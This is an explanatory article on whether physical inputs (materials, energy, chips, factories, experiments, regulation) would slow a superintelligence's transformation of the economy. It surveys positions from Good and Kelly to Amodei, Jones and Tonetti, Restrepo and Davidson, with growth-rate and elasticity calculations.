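# Whether physical resources and institutions can limit a superintelligence

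## What it means for a superintelligence to be limited by physical resources

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of AI systems, much better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. It would probably make discoveries far faster than people do, but it might not change the physical world as quickly, because using a discovery takes experiments, raw materials, energy, factories and often somebody's permission. Economists, engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much these requirements would slow physical change. Some expect them to hold it to a familiar pace for decades, and others expect the physical economy to double every year or faster.

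Overseas shipping is an everyday example of a physical limit. A company that needs a part from China can pay for air freight or wait three weeks for the boat. George Hotz, whose firm comma sells a device about as complicated as a phone, gives this example in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) and remarks that an AI beside the engine would not make the boat go faster. The company already knows which part it needs, who makes it and where it goes, and is only waiting for the ship to arrive.

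### From a discovery to its use

Definitions of superintelligence vary in how much capability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could meet that definition without owning a mine, a power station or a laboratory. What it can accomplish depends partly on the resources it starts with and on what people let it control.

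Discovery means finding out that something is true, or that a design would work, before anyone builds it at scale. Testing, building and wide use come after. Mathematics needs very few of these later steps. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and once the computer has checked it, nobody has to build anything. Software is nearly as easy to test. Quinn (2026) points out in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that a programming tool returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, whereas an AI that wants to test a protein has to get somebody to order it from a synthesis lab.

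For a protein, an alloy or a reactor, discovery and testing also overlap, because nobody knows that the design works until somebody has tried it. Then someone has to build a plant to make it in quantity, and hospitals, builders or households have to adopt it. When these steps happen in sequence, their delays add up. If a project takes five years of discovery and ten years of everything else, cutting discovery to a week still leaves about ten years. The slow steps have become the bottleneck, an input or step that limits the pace of the whole, so that adding more of the others helps little.

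### Rate, level and possibility

The claim that physical resources would limit a superintelligence could mean three things. The first is a limit on rate, meaning that change can go only so fast because, for example, cells take time to divide and concrete takes time to set. The second is a limit on level, a point beyond which change cannot continue however much time is available. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) puts one such limit at a thousand to ten thousand times current world energy use. The third is that some things cannot happen at all, such as a signal travelling faster than light or a program deciding, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running.

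Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. The amount of copper in the Earth's crust is finite, but that alone is not enough to predict how fast industry will grow over the next ten years. A year-long drug trial delays the drug by a year but doesn't limit how many drugs there will eventually be.

Absolute impossibilities are the best established of the three kinds of limit, but the least useful for most practical questions. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and theorems about what no computer can compute. But they concede that such limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Most of the dispute is therefore about rates, and some is about levels.

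### Physics, machines and rules

Limits also differ in what could loosen them. Nothing loosens a law of physics, though a clever designer may find a design that works within it. People or robots can ease a shortage of machines by building more, but that takes time and other machines. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview reported in InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) that an AI able to design a structure around the sun would still need bulldozers before it could build a bulldozer factory. A government can change a human rule in an afternoon or keep it for a century, and engineering has little influence on that choice. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, gives housing as an example. Builders have known for decades how to make better homes, yet homes cost more than ever, which she attributes to political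 will.

Ordinary delays tend to have several causes. Part of the boat's three weeks comes from physics, since the drag of water on a hull rises steeply with speed. Part comes from price, since the company could have paid for space on a cargo plane, which costs more because there are fewer planes and they burn more fuel. Customs may add days unrelated to either. Estimating how far a superintelligence could shorten a delay requires separating these causes first, because a total measured under today's conditions (three weeks for a boat, three months for a chip in Hotz's other example) is not a physical minimum.

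### Growth rates and doubling times

How quickly a shortage of machines eases depends on how quickly machines multiply, which is usually measured by their doubling time. Suppose output grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, so that after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times its starting level. Output then doubles every ln 2 / *g* years, or about 0.69 divided by *g*. A growth rate of 0.7 a year therefore doubles output in just under a year. Over a full year, output rises by about 101 percent rather than 70 percent, because the new output also grows during the year (e^0.7 is about 2.01). At low rates, the two percentages are nearly equal.

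| Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 28 years | about 276 years |
| 0.18 | 3.9 years | 38 years |
| 0.7 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 36 | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The top row is roughly the growth rate of a rich economy today. A rate of 0.18 corresponds to 20 percent a year, the highest of the AI forecasts that Fukuyama cites and doubts in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. The bottom row corresponds to doubling every week. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for that rate in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

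The right-hand column shows how a limit on the rate of growth interacts with a limit on the level of output. If output needed energy in fixed proportion, an economy that doubled every year would use up a thousandfold margin in ten years and a ten-thousandfold margin in a little over thirteen. With weekly doublings, the same margins would last ten to thirteen weeks. A full year of weekly doublings would multiply output by more than four thousand trillion, which no planet could support, so growth at that speed could only be a short burst. At today's growth rates, using up the same margins would take centuries.

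A constant growth rate gives a constant doubling time, but in some models the doubling time shrinks as the economy or the AI improves. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so output in the model grows without limit as the two-year mark approaches. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite natural systems, frictions slow growth long before that point and the curve becomes S-shaped. They say it is unknown at what point this would happen for AI.

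### Good, Kelly and Amodei

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how one clever machine could set off runaway progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way". In the passage that made the idea famous, he did not discuss who would manufacture each improved machine or how long that would take.

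Later writers called the event the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread that name, quoted Good at length in *Technological Singularity*, and some enthusiasts came to expect the change to take only days. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticized that expectation in 2008 in *Thinkism*, on his site The Technium. He quoted a scenario in which a new AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives by courier the parts of a molecular machine that can build better ones. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

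Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that one can solve any problem by thinking hard enough about it. He argued that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading the whole scientific literature, because the necessary measurements do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulation helps less than one might hope, since somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, which ages at its normal speed. Kelly granted that AI would speed science up, perhaps a lot. If he was right, there is a limit on how fast science can progress, but he did not estimate it. He needed an estimate to support his advice that readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, because experiments that take days or months rule out an overnight transformation but not a very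 large one in fifteen years.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to quantify the limits on a superintelligence, at least in biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he assumed an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body but can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what would limit it.

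Amodei framed the question using the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of an input adds while everything else stays fixed. If an air force has a hundred planes and each needs one pilot, the hundredth pilot puts another plane in the air, but the hundred-and-first adds nothing. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon.

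He named five things that could limit a superintelligence. One is the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and other people. Another is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He also listed human constraints, from the law on clinical trials to people's reluctance to change their habits, and the laws of physics. The fifth is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another ten days would require a further thousandfold improvement, so even a vastly better predictor could forecast only a little further ahead.

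Amodei wrote that, over a longer period, intelligence finds ways around most of these factors, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or by speeding up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. He estimated that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration. He was very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others and each takes a minimum time. He called all this guesswork, and it draws heavily on his own years as a biologist. The list of factors probably does too, since it has no separate entries for raw materials, electricity or factory capacity, which seldom hold up a molecular biology laboratory.

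*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes Amodei's view that AI much smarter than the kind he described would add comparatively little, on the grounds that nobody can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. Amodei had already accepted that many of them would eventually be overcome. The two disagree mainly about how soon that would happen and how far extra intelligence would speed it up.

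### Positions in 2026

Some of the boldest expectations come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). She thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would likely have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light after a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines without human labour, to begin after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first, with physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using existing American methods would double about once a year, and expects regulation to delay this but not stop it. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself,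 while automating research alone might not. On the sceptical side, Fukuyama thinks the binding constraint on growth is making real objects in a material and political world. Teslo expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever, McGrew thinks research is short of equipment rather than researchers, and Hotz rejects any sudden takeoff, though he believes machines will probably succeed humanity in the long run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but says almost no one has studied how hard it would be to build any particular technology with their help. It could name only one public attempt to estimate this, Binder's work on energy production.

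## The argument that discovery is not enough

People who doubt that a superintelligence would quickly transform the physical world mostly rely on one argument, though they seldom set out all of it. It has three premises:

1. Changing the physical world takes inputs besides intelligence, such as labour, machines, materials, energy and permission.
2. More intelligence cannot replace those inputs, or can replace only a little of them.
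3. More intelligence cannot quickly enlarge their supply.

If a system needs inputs other than intelligence, and can neither replace them nor increase their supply, it will soon run into a bottleneck, however capable it is. Few people on either side deny the need for other inputs, since a bridge takes steel whoever designs it. They disagree about how far those inputs can be replaced and how much their supply can grow. An engineer who halves the steel in each bridge makes twice as many bridges possible, and so does a steelmaker who doubles production.

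### Fukuyama's version

Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, supposes that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects, but doubts that this would make economic growth explode. He argues that humanity already has more brainpower than ever, and that a shortage of it is not what limits growth. A machine might design a better mousetrap, for example, but someone would still have to make it.

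He sees obstacles at three levels. At the material level, the planet lacks the resources to give eight billion people an American standard of living, and if China, America and Europe grew at 10 percent a year, they would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. At the engineering level, designers improve a product by trying it, watching it fail and changing it, and he thinks no superintelligence could ever simulate real objects well enough to skip this process. At the political level, people who would pay for a change or lose from it can block it, as they do with water systems in many poor cities.

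The material obstacle limits the level of output, and Fukuyama does not say how near that limit is. Growth of 10 percent a year multiplies output tenfold in about 24 years, so a limit reached "soon" could still leave time for an enormous change. His claim about simulation is stronger than he needs, because his argument holds if some tests remain necessary and each takes a while. He says least about supply. He writes that making the mousetrap requires capabilities "beyond any machine's control", which is true of a chatbot but much less obviously true of a system that runs the robots in a mousetrap factory. He does observe that companies making physical objects reach diminishing returns sooner than software companies, though he counts Tesla as a success at scaling up.

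### How easily one input replaces another

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and steel becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to aluminium, builders cut their use of steel relative to aluminium by about 5 percent. When σ is above one, output can grow without limit even if one input stays fixed, but when σ is below one, every input is essential and a fixed amount of any of them limits output.

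The standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. Let M be the work that a superintelligence could do, R everything else that production needs, and a and b positive weights. Output Y is then

Y = (a·M^p + b·R^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(a/M + b/R). As M grows, a/M shrinks towards zero but b/R stays the same, so output approaches R/b and more M eventually adds almost nothing.

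Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive how large the total gain can be. Suppose M accounts for a share s of all costs today. In a competitive economy that share equals a·(M/Y)^p, and the share of everything else, 1 − s, equals b·(R/Y)^p. Now let M become infinitely productive and keep R as it is. With σ below one, p is negative, so M^p falls to zero and output becomes (b·R^p)^(1/p). Dividing this by the original output Y gives (1 − s)^(1/p), which is the same as

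gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Suppose half of all costs go to work that a superintelligence could take over, so s is 0.5. The last column below comes from this formula, and the other two come from putting a finite improvement into the production function.

| Elasticity σ | Output if M rises 10 times | Output if M rises 1,000 times | Output if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
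| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |

When σ is below one, the other inputs are essential and output has a ceiling. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts that ceiling from a doubling of output to a 512-fold increase. Showing only that intelligence cannot do without steel or labour therefore shows very little about how much it could accomplish. Even a millionfold improvement in M, however, would leave output well short of the higher ceiling, raising it only about 88-fold.

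In the formula, output jumps once and is then proportional to R, the supply of everything other than intelligence. If R doubles every 28 years, so does output, however good the machines are at their share of the work. If R doubles every year, output does too. The elasticity, which measures how easily intelligence replaces the other inputs, determines the size of the jump, and most arguments over it concern only the jump rather than the growth rate afterwards.

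Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a pooled analysis of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds on σ, because firms also respond to high wages by automating, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the underlying tasks are. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. An input that becomes abundant loses income share only when σ is below one, so this is decent evidence for a value below one, though it cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.9. An elasticity measured over ordinary changes in wages and prices also may not hold after a thousandfold change, when people have had reason to redesign whole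 industries.

When the elasticity is low, even perfect automation brings only small gains. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and at σ = 0.5 an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that work anyone could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor reports a gain of 19 percent from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.7 the same replacement would multiply GDP by five.

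### Weak links in the American economy

A "weak link" is an essential task that holds down total output. The name goes back partly to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had become brittle in the cold, and the rest of the shuttle could not make up for them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to computing. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, since somebody still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the combustion engine and the internet spread.

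The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti built a model to see whether AI would be different. In the model, production consists of a fixed set of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a combine harvester that does the work of thirty people replaces thirty people. But one task is a poor substitute for another, so no amount of extra harvesting does much for a farm that has not sown enough seed.

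In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first because the costs are equal. The savings come in later years, as machines keep improving faster than people do. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster.

The two economists first applied the model to the past. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.2 percent a year. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the model, if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept getting better, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would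 have limited total output.

The weakest part of this accounting is the record of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

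To look ahead, the economists added research to the model. Part of each year's output goes to research, which produces ideas that improve the machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks, and output rises further. The tasks that people still do slow this loop down, because people's productivity at them grows by only 0.5 percent a year. The economists chose that figure by introspection. They ran the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

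| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | unbounded by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

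In the model, income grows hyperbolically and without bound, but the model contains only capital, labour and ideas, with no land, ore or energy that could run out. The more important result is that the feedback loop takes decades to get going even when every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have.

Growth explodes if machines take over every task, but if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, it eventually falls back to about the rate at which people improve. If machines improve as they do in private business, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because so many other tasks still depend on people during that time.

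Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in a number Φ (phi), which rises with the pace of automation and with the elasticity of substitution. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, and the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Their private business figures give a Φ of 0.95, which means long-run growth of 19 percent a year if population grows at 1 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would mean 9 percent, and 0.99 would mean 99 percent. Even the cautious run eventually reaches growth far beyond anything in American history, though it gets there very slowly. A small error in Φ also makes a large difference to the long-run growth rate.

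The figures have already changed considerably. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two gave in February, reports that full automation leads to unbounded income in about two centuries. The March version added the run based on computers, which brought the date forward to about 2060. In slides from May, Jones shows growth of 13 percent by 2040 in a scenario he calls "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long doubling trend in computer chips. The idea of weak links remained throughout. The dates depend on how fast machines are assumed to take over human tasks, which is what AI optimists and sceptics disagree about. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

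### Aiming research at the slow tasks

In the model, all ideas go into a single stock that improves all machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have intense incentives to direct research at whatever task was limiting their output. For example, if sowing limits the harvest, agricultural engineers will stop improving the combine and work on the seed drill.

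A defender of the model can answer that firms have had this incentive to automate for as long as human work has been expensive, since weak links earn high returns, as Jones says. The historical rates therefore already include whatever those firms achieved. Coey's objection has more force for a superintelligence, which could give a single difficult task more attention in a year than engineers have given it so far. Whether that would help depends on why the task has been slow to automate. Research might solve the problem if kindergartens employ people because nobody can build a robot that looks after children safely, but it probably won't if the reason is that parents want a person there.

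Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of artificial labour that grows with investment in AI instead of with the population. They would act directly on the main drag in the model, the slow growth of human labour. But machines in Jones and Tonetti's equations already replace people perfectly within any task they can do, so formally a digital worker is much like a machine that suddenly becomes good at a very large number of tasks. Adding them therefore speeds up automation, and the model already has a setting for that. If digital workers can do only what a person at a computer can do, the gain stays below a fifth at σ = 0.3 until something else can do physical work such as wiring buildings and laying pipes.

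Coey has a stronger objection to the numbers that the model holds constant. One measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and another measures how well extra research effort turns into ideas. Jones and Tonetti take both from research on human scientists, but AI could plausibly change both by searching the literature better and choosing experiments more cleverly. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models with them. So far he has given reasons to doubt the slow forecast but has not offered a rival forecast.

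A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. At that rate the economy would double about every 2.6 years, compared with 5.7 years at Jones's 13 percent. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but rejects its timetable. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building or negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth, and general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the same time.

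Bayesian Investor argues that AI learning became general about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main limit on robots. The evidence is measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. The complaint about the data is fair. The step from cognitive to physical tasks is much less secure, since it rests mostly on the expectation that robots will follow the same trend, plus a few demonstrations of dexterity. Robots also have to exist in large numbers before they affect national output, and a trend in what the best system can do is weak evidence of how many robots factories can build.

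Bayesian Investor also says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That seems too strong. If electricity became the scarce input, the same formula would apply with electricity in place of labour, and the elasticity would determine how far intelligence could make up for a limited supply. The blog post itself goes on to say that weak links will remain after 2030 and will be more like limits on energy, but it leaves open how scarce energy would be.

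### Restrepo's bottlenecks and Moravec's paradox

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers the very long run. He assumes that a finite amount of computing could do each kind of work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand or become more valuable without limit if output is to keep growing. He suggests producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as examples. Supplementary work is everything that could stay as it is while the economy grew, perhaps including crafts and hospitality.

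Restrepo's notion of a bottleneck is broader than the weak link. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above one, the economy can keep growing while some task stays fixed, so that task is not a weak link. Restrepo still counts it as a bottleneck because an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable.

His main result is that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Suppose people alone did one essential task while machines did all the others. As machine output grew, an extra hour of the human task would become more valuable, until automating it was worth whatever finite amount of computing that required. After that, output grows in proportion to computing. If computing also does the research, output's growth rate is 1 + 1/β times that of computing, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 2, computing that grows by 20 percent a year produces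 growth of about 30 percent. Growth would accelerate without limit only if the growth of computing did too.

Restrepo's argument rules out a permanent human weak link, but only under his assumption that every task can be automated with finite resources. It gives no dates, so an economy that took 75 years to automate its last bottleneck would fit his theorem as well as one that took five.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) disputes the assumption that all essential work can be automated. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Human abilities to see, walk and grip evolved over many millions of years, whereas evolution has had hardly any time to shape our ability to do algebra. Bara therefore divides work into cognitive and physical tasks, and assumes that the physical ones are far more expensive to automate,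 or in some cases impossible. If even one essential physical task can't be automated, or if the supply of computing levels off too early, people continue to do physical work indefinitely and can keep a fixed share of income.

In Bara's numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computing operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. Computing grows by about 22 percent a year, so machines can take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. These dates deserve little weight. Bara starts the example with 10^22 operations a year for the whole world, but elsewhere in the same note he gives that figure per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so correcting this reduces the 92 years to about six. He also assumes a workforce of only half a million people, and a realistic number would make the date later. The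 example does show how the amount of computing a task needs affects when machines can take it over. At his growth rate, each tenfold increase in the computing needed adds about 11.5 years.

Cost can also delay the automation of a task long after somebody has shown how to do it. *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites an estimate that for many tasks computer vision can already perform, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also argue, in Restrepo's favour, that AI need not master every kind of work, only some set of tasks that can sustain growth by itself. A shortage of human athletes, for example, would not stop the economy from expanding.

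### Scarce people and scarce materials

Restrepo accounts for physical work by treating his supply of computing as a bundle of computing and energy, which he assumes grows without limit. Much of the argument about physical limits concerns that assumption. Thompson and colleagues object that his production function includes only labour and computing, while inputs such as rare earth minerals might restrict growth whatever AI could do. They note that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy, as well as workers, to produce Restrepo's results. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if the economy depends on other finite resources, but replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

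Jones and Tonetti's model includes no physical resources. Its weak links are tasks that people still do, and its growth of 2.5 percent in 2075 comes from a shortage of people, whose number and skill rise slowly and who cannot be manufactured. The model therefore does not show that ore or electricity limits growth, though discussions of weak links can easily give that impression. Jones often explains the idea to audiences with physical examples, including the Challenger's O-rings, supply chains during the Covid pandemic and the ASML machines used to make computer chips. Conversable Economist follows an account of weak links with the remark that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

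Once machines can do all the work, output in the model depends only on the stock of machines and how good they are, and its growth explodes. Anyone who thinks that physical inputs would prevent this needs separate evidence, because we cannot infer how well better design can replace copper from an elasticity measured between capital and labour, or how fast machines could build power stations from the slow improvement of human workers. Some physical inputs, such as land, are nearly fixed, but others, such as solar panels, are made in factories, and their supply could grow as fast as machines can make more machines.

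## Chips and electricity as limits on the intelligence itself

Jones and Tonetti assumed that machine work becomes infinitely productive and asked what else would limit output. But physical resources would also limit a superintelligence's own thinking. An AI model produces answers by doing arithmetic on chips, which need electricity, and a given set of chips can run only so many copies of a model at a given speed.

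Binder's growth calculation includes a server that performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power about 83,000 of these servers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. At 10^15, a gigawatt could run 2.5 million minds at human speed, or 25,000 at a hundred times human speed. The smallest version of Amodei's "country of geniuses", a million copies at ten times human speed, would need four gigawatts. If Carlsmith's figure is a hundred times too low, it would need 400 gigawatts, which is most of the electricity the United States uses.

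Better software gets more out of the same chips, so researchers speak of effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, effective compute triples without any new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms alone had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026. It cites estimates of recent software progress that are mostly between threefold and tenfold a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

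### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could rise.

| Source of growth | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) |
| Chip technology of the present kind | about 2 |
| Chip technology near Landauer's limit | about 6, including those 2 |
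| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, E is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Davidson and his co-authors round this down to 3 × 10^20 and assume that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about three million times the 10^13 or so that chips could perform when the paper was written. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed this limit.

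The software figure is by far the weakest. It starts from an estimate that a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. The three researchers guessed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29, and they assumed that each of its operations would be about as useful as one in a brain. On those figures, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people do. They then added 4 to 12 more for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, based on work that Davidson had not yet published. The resulting range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a hundred million, and its midpoint of 13 deserves little trust.

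Multiplying hardware gains by software gains is also questionable. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing once they needed more hardware than was available, and AI would stop improving until somebody built more chips. Thirteen orders of magnitude of software improvement might then be possible in theory but unreachable on today's machines.

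The production figure depends on physics and on how much of the world's electricity people choose to give AI. It assumes that AI's share rises a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power on Earth multiplies energy capture by 3,000. These limits on the level of intelligence are still distant. If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take more than 13 years to use up the two orders of magnitude available from present chip technology and the five from production.

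### Whether AI research would run short of experiments

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI software. If they did all of it, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI systems to do this work, and they would find the next improvement sooner. But new training methods need testing, which takes computing power. Researchers disagree about whether limited computing power would stop this feedback loop before it had gone far.

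In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that progress on a fixed stock of chips would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. They reach this conclusion by treating thinking and experiments as complementary. Knowing of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, they borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they concede that it can't show how far thinking could replace them.

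In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson calculates that if thinking and computing have equal weight, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that unlimited AI researchers could make software progress at most six times faster than today. That would still be dramatic while it lasted, because software efficiency at least triples each year on most estimates, and six years of such progress in one would multiply it by about 700. The pace would fall as ideas became harder to find. This may be why Epoch AI expects so much less, though Davidson could not work out where its figure came from.

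He doubts the borrowed elasticity anyway, partly because economists have usually measured it over only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. They have also measured the effect of having more workers, rather than cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. He thinks a laboratory with unlimited talent could run smaller tests, stop failures early and optimise every part of its software, so a ceiling below ten times today's pace seems implausible to him. His conclusion depends heavily on this last argument, which is based on his own judgement and on conversations with researchers.

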